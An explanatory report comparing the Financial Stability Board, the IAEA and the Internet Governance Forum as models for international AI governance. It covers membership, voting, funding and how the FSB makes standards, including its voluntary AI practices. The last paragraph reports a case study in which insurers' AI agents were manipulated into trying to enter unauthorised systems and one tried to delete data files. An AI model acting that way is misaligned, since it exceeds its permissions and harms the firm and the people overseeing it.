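# Models for an international body to govern digital technologies and AI: the Financial Stability Board, the IAEA and the Internet Governance Forum compared

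## The three bodies and why they are proposed as models

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) are international bodies for finance, nuclear energy and the internet. None of them governs artificial intelligence (AI), but they often come up in discussions of AI and of digital technologies generally. This is because people who want a new international body tend to model it on an existing one, and these three work in very different ways. In the FSB, finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators agree on policies that are not legally binding. The IAEA sends inspectors into states that have accepted inspection. The IGF is an open annual meeting under the United Nations (UN) where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy but do not make decisions.

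### Where they came from

The leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), a group of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at their London summit in April 2009, during the global financial crisis. Its predecessor was the Financial Stability Forum. In the late 1990s the finance ministers and central bank governors of the smaller Group of Seven (G7) had asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's central bank, how the world's financial supervisors might cooperate better. On his advice they founded the Forum, which first met in Washington in April 1999, according to the FSB's *History of the FSB*. The 2009 reform admitted the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission, and committed members to periodic reviews, among other obligations, according to *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009), a press release from the Bank for International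 Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which serves central banks. The FSB looks for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinates the work of national authorities and standard-setting bodies such as the Basel Committee, which writes the detailed rules that national regulators then adopt for banks. The FSB was not created by treaty, and since January 2013 it has been a not-for-profit association under Swiss law.

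The IAEA rests on a treaty that took more than a decade to achieve. Governments first tried to bring nuclear energy under international control between 1946 and 1948 and failed, as Goldschmidt (1977) recounts in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. US President Dwight Eisenhower revived the idea on 8 December 1953 in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. In October 1956, 81 nations unanimously approved the agency's founding treaty, its Statute, according to the IAEA's *History*. The treaty came into force on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA's *Statute* page. This required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agency spreads peaceful nuclear technology and tries to ensure that its help serves no military purpose. In return for help with a nuclear project,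 a state must accept safeguards on that project, meaning accounting, monitoring and inspection to detect any diversion of nuclear material.

The IGF came out of a long diplomatic argument over how much say governments should have in a network that private and technical organisations ran from day to day. The UN's World Summit on the Information Society took up the matter in Geneva in 2003 and again in Tunis in November 2005, where governments adopted the summit's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). The Tunis Agenda recognises policy authority over internet issues as the sovereign right of states, but it also credits the existing arrangements, "with the private sector taking the lead in day-to-day operations", with having worked. To continue discussing the points that remained open, governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum by the second quarter of 2006, with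 no oversight function and no power to bind anyone, and to report within five years on whether it should continue. In December 2025 governments made it a permanent forum of the UN, in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*.

### Four terms

Binding authority is the power to impose legal duties on states or companies. The European Union has this authority over firms that sell AI in Europe, which face fines if they break its AI Act.

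The Financial Stability Board (FSB) relies on soft law, meaning agreed rules that carry no legal obligation and work through reputation, peer pressure or market access. In the FSB's Charter, members commit to implementing international financial standards, but under Article 23 the Charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations" (Financial Stability Board, 2012). A country that ignores a standard breaks its commitment in front of its peers, but no court can enforce the standard.

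The difference between hard and soft law is one of degree. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe hard law as a combination of precise wording, legal obligation and delegation to a third party. A rule becomes softer as any of these weakens, and they can weaken separately. A banking standard may be very precise without being legally binding, and a binding treaty may be too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Abbott and Snidal add that states and firms often prefer softer forms, so an agreement without legal force need not be a failed attempt at a treaty.

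The members of a multilateral body are states or their authorities. A nuclear company, for example, cannot join the IAEA. In a multi-stakeholder body, companies, technical experts and civil society take part alongside governments, so a telecoms ministry, a software firm and a digital-rights group may all speak in the same IGF session. Official texts use these terms more loosely, and the Tunis Agenda describes the IGF as both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder" in one sentence. Its working definition of internet governance also gives governments, business and civil society a part only "in their respective roles", a phrase the UN General Assembly repeated in 2025. Taking part therefore does not imply an equal say, and the documents do not specify how unequal it may be.

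### Why digital technologies raise the question

A country makes rules for its own territory, but digital services often cross borders. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on possible models for AI, describes a case in which a developer in one country builds an AI system, someone in a second country misuses it, and the harm, perhaps from a cyberattack, occurs in a third. The government whose citizens are harmed may have no power over the developer, and the government that does may feel no urgency because it sees no harm at home.

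National rules also differ, sometimes on purpose. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrasted the EU's binding act, written largely to protect fundamental rights, with China's binding rules, which served mainly to control information, and the United States' reliance at the time on voluntary commitments from companies. Such differences burden companies that operate internationally and give them a reason to base themselves where the rules are lightest.

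Private companies build most of the advanced AI systems and share too little about them for governments to assess them independently. A body made up only of officials would have to learn the facts from the firms it wanted to oversee. Models from an earlier period fit this situation awkwardly, above all the IAEA, whose founders were dealing with a technology that governments themselves had developed. Microsoft concludes that national regulation and international agreements should build on industry standards. The point about expertise is fair, but Microsoft sells AI and would help to write those standards.

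If only a handful of countries and companies can build the most capable AI systems, an arrangement needs only their agreement to have some effect. But they compete with each other, and the Carnegie paper treats that rivalry as a powerful incentive against any global rules.

Each of the three bodies appeals to people with a different main concern about governing digital technologies and AI. Those who fear that states or companies would break their promises look to the IAEA and its inspectors. In 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an "IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. The FSB attracts those who doubt that a treaty is achievable, because national regulators could begin work without one. One proposal modelled on it is a Digital Stability Board.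 *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), reports another, a global "technology stability" body proposed by Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former chair of the FSB. The IGF suits people who think that no arrangement will last unless companies, engineers and poorer countries take part. The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together governments and "all relevant stakeholders", is similar to the IGF.

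In March 2024, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* reported that the search for a single institution had faded and forecast a patchwork of overlapping ones. That assessment now looks a little premature. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible international oversight body.

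### Four functions for comparing them

Saying that AI needs "an IAEA" or "an FSB" leaves most of the design unstated, because each body combines several arrangements that could be adopted separately. The table compares who decides in each body, how it makes rules (if it does), how it checks whether members comply, and what happens when one does not. It draws on the founding documents: the Charter of the Financial Stability Board, the Statute of the IAEA and the Tunis Agenda of the World Summit on the Information Society.

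| | Who decides | How it makes rules | How it checks compliance | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | National financial authorities, standard-setting bodies and international financial institutions, by consensus | Coordinates the standard-setting bodies; helps to develop standards where there are gaps | Members review each other; the FSB monitors how far they have carried out agreed standards | A report on how well members keep their commitments; no legal penalty |
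| IAEA | Member states, through a General Conference and a smaller Board of Governors | Adopts safety standards; concludes safeguards agreements with states | Inspectors, with access to places, data and people | The Board demands correction and reports the state to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly; the state may lose assistance and membership rights |
| IGF | Nobody; participants discuss | Makes none; may offer recommendations | Does not check | Nothing, as there is no rule to break |

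Membership alone does not give the IAEA all the powers shown in its row. Under the Statute, inspectors have rights of access only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements where the parties have asked for safeguards, so a state can join without opening all its nuclear sites. Wider duties came later, chiefly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The agency's safety standards are weaker still, because they apply to a state's own nuclear activities only if that state requests it. Much of the IAEA's authority therefore depends on consent, and some of its rules are soft law, even though people cite it as the model of hard international control.

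The checking column in the FSB row shows that the organisation has its members examine one another and reports on what they find, even though it has no legal force. A new body could therefore be designed to check its members without the authority to bind them. Whether that is enough depends on the national tier, the domestic laws and regulators that turn an international standard into something a bank must obey.

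After a workshop with specialists on several of these institutions, Microsoft concluded roughly that it is more useful to ask which functions AI needs than which institution it resembles. One limit of this approach is that the parts of an institution may depend on each other. The IAEA's inspectors gained entry partly because the agency had something to offer in return, so anyone who copies the inspections without the offer has to explain why states would agree.

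### Other models in the literature

The fullest map of the alternatives comes from Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, a review that covers forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies. They sort institutions by purpose into seven models:

1. scientific consensus-building
2. political consensus-building and norm-setting
3. coordination of policy and regulation
4. enforcement of standards or restrictions
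5. stabilisation and emergency response
6. international joint research
7. distribution of benefits or access

Their examples of scientific consensus-building include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. They list the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) under policy coordination and the European physics laboratory CERN under joint research.

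The three bodies fit the scheme unevenly. The IAEA is the most prominent example of enforcement, but it also appears under policy coordination and, because of its nuclear fuel bank, under the distribution of benefits. Maas and Villalobos place the FSB under stabilisation and emergency response, which describes the crisis that led to its creation better than its daily work. The first article of its Charter is about coordinating regulators, so it would fit just as well under policy coordination. The IGF fits best under political consensus-building, where the review mentions the World Summits on the Information Society as a precedent for AI diplomacy.

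Scholars have scrutinised these models to very different degrees. In 2023, Maas and Villalobos found many proposals for an enforcement body and correspondingly many objections. They found few proposals for a stabilisation body, such as an "FSB for AI", and hardly any criticism of the idea, which they attributed to the small number of proposals.

Maas and Villalobos treat copying an existing institution as only one of five approaches. Governments could instead regulate at home and count on the effects spreading abroad, apply existing international law to AI, give existing organisations new tasks, or invent something with no precedent. They warn that states have lately leaned towards extending old norms and adapting old institutions, and that US policy has moved away from treaties and towards nonbinding agreements. If these trends continue, they favour a body modelled on the FSB over one modelled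 on the IAEA, whatever the merits of either.

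## Who belongs, who votes and who pays

The IAEA is by far the largest of the three bodies, with 180 member states and a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). The FSB cost 15.2 million Swiss francs in the year to March 2026 and had about 38 staff, according to its annual accounts (FSB, 2026). The IGF has no members and depends on donations.

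| | FSB | IAEA | IGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Association under Swiss law | Treaty organisation | Part of the UN |
| Who belongs | Authorities from 24 countries and territories and the EU; 10 international bodies | 180 states | No members; anyone may attend |
| Who decides | A Plenary of 70 seats, by consensus | A Board of 35 states and a General Conference of all members, by majority vote | Nobody; an advisory group of about 40 people plans the programme |
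| Staff | About 38 | About 2,500 | A small UN secretariat in Geneva |
| Money | CHF 15.2 million, nearly all from one sponsor | €442.1 million in the regular budget, plus donations | Donations; the host country bears much of the cost of the annual meeting |

### Seats without votes at the FSB

The members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are institutions rather than countries. Article 5 of its Charter makes finance ministries, central banks, financial regulators, standard-setting bodies and international financial institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) eligible for membership. The FSB still cites this 2012 text as its governing document. Companies cannot join, but the chair may invite them to particular sessions after consulting the members.

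Article 11 ties the number of seats to the size of a country's economy, the activity of its financial markets and the way it organises financial supervision. In the March 2026 list, eleven countries have three seats each, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. Another eleven have two, and Hong Kong and Singapore have one each. Singapore has only one seat despite being a large financial centre because its central bank is also its financial regulator. The European Union's own institutions hold three seats and five EU countries hold another 13, which gives the EU 16 of the 70 seats.

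The Plenary decides by consensus and never votes, so three seats do not give a country three votes. They let it send more officials to meetings and give it more candidates for the standing committees, which do much of the work between meetings and normally draw their members from the Plenary. The Charter does not define consensus. On paper, Argentina can hold up a text as easily as the United States can, though it would probably find it harder to keep objecting.

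Russia still has three seats on the list, but according to a footnote, its authorities "have agreed not to participate in FSB meetings at present". This agreement avoided the problem of expulsion. The Plenary decides on membership by consensus, so it is unclear how the FSB could expel a member that refused to go.

### Designated and elected seats at the IAEA

Only states can join the IAEA. A state that was not among the founders needs a recommendation from the Board of Governors and the approval of the General Conference, and must then accept the IAEA's Statute. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference elects part of the Board and approves the budget, but if it rejects the budget, it can only send it back to the Board with recommendations. The 35 states on the Board therefore hold most of the power.

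States join the Board by designation or election. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members. Ten are the states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of raw materials such as uranium. The Statute divides the world into eight areas, and the outgoing Board adds the most advanced state from each area that has none of the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years. It must choose five from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from the Far East and from South East Asia and the Pacific. The last two seats are open to several areas in Africa and Asia.

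Elected members cannot stand again for the next term, but designated members can return every year, so the leading nuclear states in effect never leave. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) shows from the IAEA's archives that governments were arguing about this before the agency existed. In 1956 India warned that a few industrialised countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation". From 2015 Iran complained of the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) make a similar objection in *AI Global Governance*, a human-rights assessment of models for an AI body. They say the Board leans heavily towards the Global North and the existing nuclear powers. The complaint fits the designated seats better than the elected ones, since 15 of the 22 elected seats go to areas outside Europe and North America.

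Enlarging the Board has proved very hard. It began with 23 seats and reached 35 through three amendments, the last of which made room for China and took effect in 1990. In October 1999 the General Conference approved a further amendment to raise the number to 43, but it is still not in force. Two-thirds of all members must ratify it, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. The number required also rises as new members join. Mayhew's figures show that it grew from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or about 1.3 a year, while eight members ratified the amendment between 2017 and 2025, or one a year. At those rates the amendment will never take effect.

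A further condition is that the Board must adopt a list placing every member state in one of the eight areas, and 90% of those voting in the General Conference must confirm it. No such list exists. The IAEA's secretariat does not assign states to areas, and the groups of states that represent the areas do not have to admit anyone. During the 1998 negotiations, the Arab members said they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace.

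States that belong to no group cannot stand for election to the IAEA's main decision-making body. Kazakhstan spent about thirty years trying to join one. In 2025 it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat, and after hurried negotiations the Far East group let it in. Twelve member states are still outside every group and so cannot be elected, although the IAEA is formally open to all states on the principle of "sovereign equality".

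### An open door at the IGF

The IGF avoids these disputes because it has no seats to distribute. Anyone can register for the meeting without showing that they represent a country or an interest. The programme still has to be settled, and the UN Secretary-General appoints the advisory group that plans it, with members from governments, companies, technical organisations and civil society.

The Internet Governance Forum's advisory group has some influence because it helps decide which subjects get a main session. A government that wants a subject on the agenda has to persuade people from companies and campaign groups as well as other diplomats. But the group cannot commit anyone to a policy, so a seat on it carries much less power than one on the IAEA's Board. The forum is open, but participants need the time and often the money to travel. A large technology company can send a team every year,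 while a small charity or a poor country's telecoms ministry may be unable to send anyone.

### Who pays

The FSB does not charge its members. It cost 15.2 million Swiss francs to run in the year to March 2026, of which the BIS, which central banks own, covered 14.9 million. The IMF and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority contributed the rest. The BIS also provides free offices, computers and meeting rooms in Basel. The FSB owns nothing and employs nobody directly. Its staff have contracts with the BIS or with the institutions that lend them. American staff must pay US income tax on salaries that Switzerland exempts, and refunding that tax cost 1.6 million francs, about a tenth of the year's total.

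The 2012 Charter gave one of the FSB's committees the task of looking for other sources of money, but the BIS still provides 98% of the funding. Its agreement with the FSB runs until January 2028 and renews automatically for five years unless either side gives at least a year's notice. In theory, the BIS could withdraw nearly all the FSB's funding, but this seems unlikely while so many of the FSB's members are central banks. The arrangement has one clear advantage over dues: no finance ministry can put pressure on the FSB by paying late.

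IAEA members pay assessed contributions, meaning dues set by a formula. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) shows how the formula works for 2026:

- The starting point is the scale that the UN uses for its own budget. The state at the top of that scale, the United States, has a UN rate of 22% but an IAEA base rate of 25%.
- The 21 states at the bottom have a rate of 0.001% each.
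- The agency multiplies every other state's UN rate by about 0.962, so that all the rates add up to 100%.
- Safeguards have a separate account of €172 million out of a total of €439 million. Many states used to pay a reduced share of it, and the agency is phasing out the discount. One category still pays only 88% of its base rate, and 32 states without a discount make up the difference.

For the United States this comes to at least €110 million.

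Dues do not cover everything the IAEA is supposed to do. Its secretariat proposed a budget for 2026 and 2027 that kept pace with inflation, but member states agreed to hold the amount flat, €51 million less than proposed over the two years. The IAEA puts its total resources for 2026 at €759 million, but that includes €188 million for activities that have no funding until a donor pays for them. Voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of the agency's revenue in 2025, according to the G77 (2026), a group of developing countries at the UN. The group warned that relying too much on donors could harm the agency's independence.

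That worry seems justified, because a state that pays dues helps fund whatever the members have jointly approved, while a donor can choose the projects it likes. John Carlson and John Tilemann, who was chief of staff to two heads of the IAEA, describe the shift towards donor funding in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 column in The Korea Times. They write that large Western contributors, working together as the Geneva Group, pressed for flat budgets across the UN system and then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. The IGF is even more exposed because it has relied on donors from the beginning.

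### What one large state can do

The FSB decides by consensus rather than by vote, so a large state can block a decision. It seldom needs to, because recommendations are not binding, and a government that dislikes one can let it pass and then not carry it out. This probably makes consensus easier to reach than in a body whose decisions bind every member.

A large state can also change what the others can agree on. John Schindler, the FSB's secretary general, said in a speech in July 2026 that consensus had always shifted as members and governments changed, and that the recent shifts had perhaps been larger or faster. He attributed this partly to finance ministries, which bring their governments' priorities to the discussions. Canales and her co-authors had seen the FSB's direct dealings with national financial authorities as a strength, because they protect those authorities to some extent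 from political pressure. Schindler's account suggests that this protection is weak. After an election in a major economy, the FSB may drop a subject without a formal veto.

A large state can be outvoted in the IAEA because each Board member has one vote and most decisions need only a simple majority of those present and voting, or 18 votes if everyone votes. The 22 elected members can reach that number without any of the 13 designated members. For example, the Board has passed resolutions against Iran by majority vote. Budgets need two-thirds, or 24 votes if everyone votes, so any 12 members can block one, and the designated members can do so by themselves. An amendment to the Statute binds every member once two-thirds have ratified it, including those that voted against it. A state that cannot accept the change can leave the agency by giving written notice.

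States could tolerate majority voting at the IAEA partly because they had limited what could be put to a vote. Its Board of Governors can find that a state has broken the safeguards agreement it accepted, but it cannot impose a stricter one by majority vote. Anyone who proposes majority voting for a new body should say which decisions it would cover.

Losing its vote at the IAEA matters less to a state that pays a quarter of the budget. Under Article XIX of the Statute, a member loses its vote only when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two years, so it can owe almost two years' contributions and still vote. For the United States, that is well over €200 million, or about half the annual regular budget. The General Conference can also let a member that has reached the limit keep its vote if the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

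In May 2026 the EU expressed strong concern that €124.2 million was outstanding, nearly a third of the IAEA's dues for 2025. In a statement to the Board the following month, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the EU repeated the director general's warning that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not yet paid, including some of those with the largest bills. Carlson and Tilemann name the United States and China, which together account for 45% of the budget, and call their delays "bullying behaviour". The motive is hard to establish from outside, and the delays may have domestic causes. Whatever the reason, late payment has the same effect on an agency that carries out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year.

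The IGF holds no votes and makes no decisions that a large state could block. Large states and large companies can both ignore its discussions without penalty. Governments could once have ended the forum by letting its mandate lapse. They gave up that option when they made the forum permanent, although they can still decline to fund it.

### The objection that the FSB leaves most countries out

Most countries have no seat at the FSB. Canales and her co-authors object that it draws its participants mostly from the Global North and may therefore pursue financial stability at the expense of people in developing countries. They want any AI body modelled on it to be much more inclusive.

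The membership list supports part of this. By the usual classification, ten of the 25 jurisdictions are emerging or developing economies. They hold 24 of the 60 seats that belong to countries and the EU, including three each for China, India and Brazil. Small and poor countries are much less well represented, and South Africa is the only African member. The FSB's staff are 72% European, 14% from the Americas and 14% from Asia. None are from Africa, although the Charter calls for a balance of regions.

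Defenders can reply that the FSB works because it has few members and senior representatives. The world's largest banks all have their headquarters in member jurisdictions, so an agreement among those members covers the firms most likely to spread a crisis. The Charter also requires each authority to send its head or a close deputy, who can commit the institution without seeking approval first. Schindler argued in his speech that senior people "enable decisions". But they help only if they attend, and in the same speech he complained of a tendency to delegate attendance "down to the lowest level that will be accepted". He also noted that the Plenary meets in person only twice a year.

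The argument from size is weaker than it looks, because the FSB's Plenary has 70 seats, twice as many as the IAEA's Board. The Plenary does include fewer countries, but the difference is only 25 jurisdictions against 35 states. The FSB needs to limit that number mainly because it decides by consensus. The IAEA admits nearly every country and still leaves most decisions to a few dozen. As a result, its members quarrel permanently over which countries those should be, and its treaty makes the answer almost impossible to change, whereas the FSB can reassign its seats whenever its members agree.

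The FSB responds to the objection by consulting non-members. It runs six regional groups, in which its members meet authorities from about 70 other jurisdictions to discuss risks and comment on the FSB's plans. The groups held ten meetings in person in the year to March 2026, an average of fewer than two each. Non-members can give their views there and probably get some early warning of new standards, but they have no part in the decision, since only the Plenary adopts standards and a regional group cannot stop one. The groups are also meant to promote the FSB's policies in their regions, so countries that had no say in a standard come under some pressure to apply it. Roughly half the world's countries belong neither to the FSB nor to a regional group.

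The FSB appears to accept that the groups could do more. In 2026 it appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, governor of the Saudi central bank, to advise on how to increase their contribution, according to the FSB's *Governance* page. Saudi Arabia already has two seats. Public consultation adds little, at least on the latest figures, as the FSB held one in the year to March 2026 and received nine public responses. Regional consultation therefore does more to give outsiders a hearing than to give them a say in decisions. How much their lack of a say matters depends on whether a country outside the FSB can decline its standards in practice, or whether banks, investors and lenders will expect it to follow them anyway.

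## How the Financial Stability Board makes standards

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) writes a few standards itself, but most of those it promotes come from specialist standard-setting bodies: the Basel Committee for banks, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) for securities markets and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) for insurers. Each brings together the national regulators in its field and is a member of the FSB.

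### The mandate

Article 2 of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) Charter lists ten tasks. Some involve monitoring the financial system, such as assessing its weaknesses and running early-warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund. Others prepare for trouble at large cross-border firms, such as setting guidelines for supervisory colleges, in which regulators from several countries oversee the same bank. The FSB also promotes implementation of what its members have agreed. The last item lets members add any other task they agree on within the Charter's framework.

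The FSB and the specialist standard-setting bodies jointly review those bodies' policy work to make sure it is timely and leaves no gaps. The FSB cannot give them orders, because Article 6 protects their independence and requires only that they report to it on their work. In practice it has more influence than this suggests, because the chairs of the main specialist bodies sit in its Plenary with central bank governors and heads of regulatory agencies, many of whose institutions also belong to those bodies. Some of the people making a request in the Plenary will therefore also have to carry it out.

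The second provision, Article 2(3), allows the FSB to develop standards itself or coordinate their development. It applies when a gap in regulation threatens financial stability and the subject either falls outside the remit of every other standard-setter or cuts across several sectors. Even then, the FSB is supposed to work with the specialist bodies.

### From a concern to a published text

The Charter gives each committee its functions but does not fix a sequence, so this section describes the usual route. A concern typically starts with the Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities, which monitors the financial system and proposes action to the Plenary. The G20 can also request work directly. The FSB delivered its 2026 reports on AI and several other subjects at the request of the United States, which held the G20 presidency, according to an FSB release reprinted in *FSB Chair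 Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

The Standing Committee on Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation then considers what regulators should do, ranks priorities and identifies missing rules. If the subject belongs to one sector, that sector's standard-setter is the natural body to handle it. Otherwise, a working group, which may include people from outside the FSB's membership, can draft a text. A Steering Committee keeps the work moving between Plenary meetings and prepares options for the Plenary to decide on.

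Under Article 3 of its Charter, the FSB "should consult widely" with its members, non-member authorities and the private sector, and should have a structured process for public consultation. Since the Charter creates no legal obligations, nobody can challenge an FSB standard in court on the grounds that the consultation was poor. In the United States, by contrast, a court can strike down a regulator's rule if the regulator wrongly skipped the public comment stage.

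The Plenary adopts the final text by consensus. It can adopt reports, principles, standards, recommendations or guidance, but the Charter does not define these terms. In Article 6, members promise to implement standards but not guidance, so a government that dislikes a proposal may accept it more easily if it is called guidance.

Finally, the FSB reports to the G20's finance ministers, central bank governors and heads of government. Its *Reports to the G20* page lists 269 documents, many of them letters and progress reports. The heads of government can endorse a standard, which adds no legal force but makes it awkward for their own finance ministries to ignore it.

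### A worked example: loss-absorbing capacity

The 2008 crisis showed that when a very large bank was about to fail, governments could either let it collapse and disrupt lending and payments or rescue it with public money. The FSB's standard on total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) addresses this problem by requiring the largest banks to raise part of their funding from shares and from debt that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails. According to the FSB's *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Principles and Term Sheet* (2015), the aim is for such a bank to fail in an orderly way, with its critical functions still running and no loss of public funds.

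No single existing body covered the failure of global banks. The Basel Committee already set the capital that a bank needs while it is in business, but dealing with a failed global bank also involves finance ministries, the authorities that take over failing banks, and regulators in every country where it operates.

The FSB published a draft of the TLAC standard in November 2014, in consultation with the Basel Committee. It proposed a minimum of 16% to 20% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, according to Euromoney's *TLAC*, and took comments until February 2015. The two bodies also studied how different minimums would affect the banks. The FSB received 62 comment letters and kept the draft's overall structure but changed some details, according to its *Overview of the post-consultation revisions to the TLAC Principles and Term Sheet* (2015). It published the final standard on 9 November 2015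 and, according to the law firm Orrick, submitted it to G20 leaders for endorsement at their Antalya summit a week later.

A bank must pass two tests. The first uses risk-weighted assets, in which a safe government bond may count as zero and an ordinary business loan at its full value. The second uses leverage exposure, which counts nearly everything in full, however safe it seems. The FSB (2015) set the minimums at 16% of risk-weighted assets and 6% of leverage exposure from January 2019, rising to 18% and 6.75% from January 2022. The bank must meet whichever amount is higher. The table shows the calculation for two imaginary banks of the same size.

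| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage exposure | €2,000 billion | €2,000 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets | €800 billion | €600 billion |
| 18% of risk-weighted assets | €144 billion | €108 billion |
| 6.75% of leverage exposure | €135 billion | €135 billion |
| **Minimum since January 2022** | **€144 billion** | **€135 billion** |

Bank B's assets are safer on paper, so under the first test alone it would need €36 billion less than Bank A. The second test reduces the difference to €9 billion. It is stricter than the first whenever risk-weighted assets are below 37.5% of leverage exposure, and the threshold was the same under the 2019 ratios. It is useful because banks calculate risk weights partly with their own models, which can be wrong.

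Suppose that Bank A meets its minimum with €64 billion of capital, which is the basic Basel requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, and €80 billion of suitable debt. The bank then loses €80 billion. The loss wipes out the capital and €16 billion of the debt. The authorities turn the remaining €64 billion of debt into shares, and the bank again has the capital it started with. Its shareholders and lenders have paid for the failure. (A real bank would also hold the extra capital buffers that Basel requires on top, and the authorities would probably step in before all its capital had gone.)

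The ratios are minimums, and national authorities can require more, as Mondaq's *TLAC* notes. A global bank has subsidiaries in many countries, and each host country wants enough loss-absorbing funds within its own borders. The FSB left the authorities some discretion over how to divide these funds, and Mondaq expected "intense negotiation" among each bank's regulators.

Banks based in emerging markets received much more time. They had until January 2025 to reach the first pair of ratios and have until January 2028 to reach the second. The deadlines would come sooner if corporate debt markets in those economies reached 55% of GDP within five years. This condition suggests an economic reason for the delay, since a bank cannot issue such debt without investors to buy it. But in 2015 all the emerging-market banks on the FSB's list of the largest banks were Chinese, and China could have blocked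 the standard in the Plenary, so the longer timetable was probably one of the concessions made to reach consensus.

### Guidance on AI in finance

The FSB has moved more cautiously on AI. In 2017 and 2024, it published assessments of how AI might affect financial stability. Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's secretariat, summed up the position in slides for a seminar at the Bank of Finland: AI could amplify weaknesses in the financial system, existing rules dealt with many of them, and more work was needed because of gaps in the data.

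The next step was therefore to improve the data. In October 2025 the FSB published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) for the G20. The report drew on a survey of members, interviews with authorities and discussions with outsiders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). The FSB proposed indicators that authorities could use to track financial firms' adoption of AI, including indirect ones where no direct measure exists. In a case study of firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers, it examined how critical each service was, how concentrated the market was and how easily a firm could switch.

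Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that the FSB found regulators at an "early stage" of this monitoring. Dependence on suppliers was among the hardest risks to track, partly because firms and their suppliers disclosed too little.

The FSB then drafted a set of 12 practices for financial firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and released the draft for comment on 10 June. The work went through the regulatory cooperation committee, chaired by Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve. Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank led the drafting group. Four practices cover how the whole firm is run, and the first of these makes the firm's board responsible for overall direction. Six cover particular uses of AI, from assessing the risk of a planned use to testing it and keeping people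 in charge of it. The last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers.

The draft offers firms a "menu" of options. On explainability, for example, a firm should consider using a model that people can understand, or add other controls if it uses one that they can't. The FSB expects more of a large bank that uses AI in critical functions than of a small firm that uses it for minor tasks. It also advises firms to consider the risks of not using AI, such as missing frauds that a model would have caught.

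The FSB said that the practices "are not intended to establish an international standard". Given the promise in Article 6, this meant that members were not committing themselves to implement anything. The practices are also much less precise than the standard on loss-absorbing capacity. Supervisors can check a bank's figures against that standard's 18% to the nearest million, but they could easily disagree about whether a bank's oversight of AI is "appropriate and effective".

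The public had six weeks to comment, and the FSB held an online event in July to explain the draft. The FSB (2026) lists banking associations from the United States, Germany and Spain among the respondents, along with insurers, AI companies and the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of financial regulators mostly from developing countries. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other financial firms, broadly supported the draft. It liked the freedom to adapt existing procedures and asked the FSB to coordinate with other standard-setters so that rules would not diverge, according to the GFMA's *Global Correspondence* page. This support is unsurprising, since the practices were voluntary and a global bank can follow one international text more cheaply than twenty national ones.

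The final version appeared on 15 October 2026, in time for that day's meeting of G20 finance ministers. It kept the 12 practices and their voluntary status. The main changes concerned AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans". In one case study, a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

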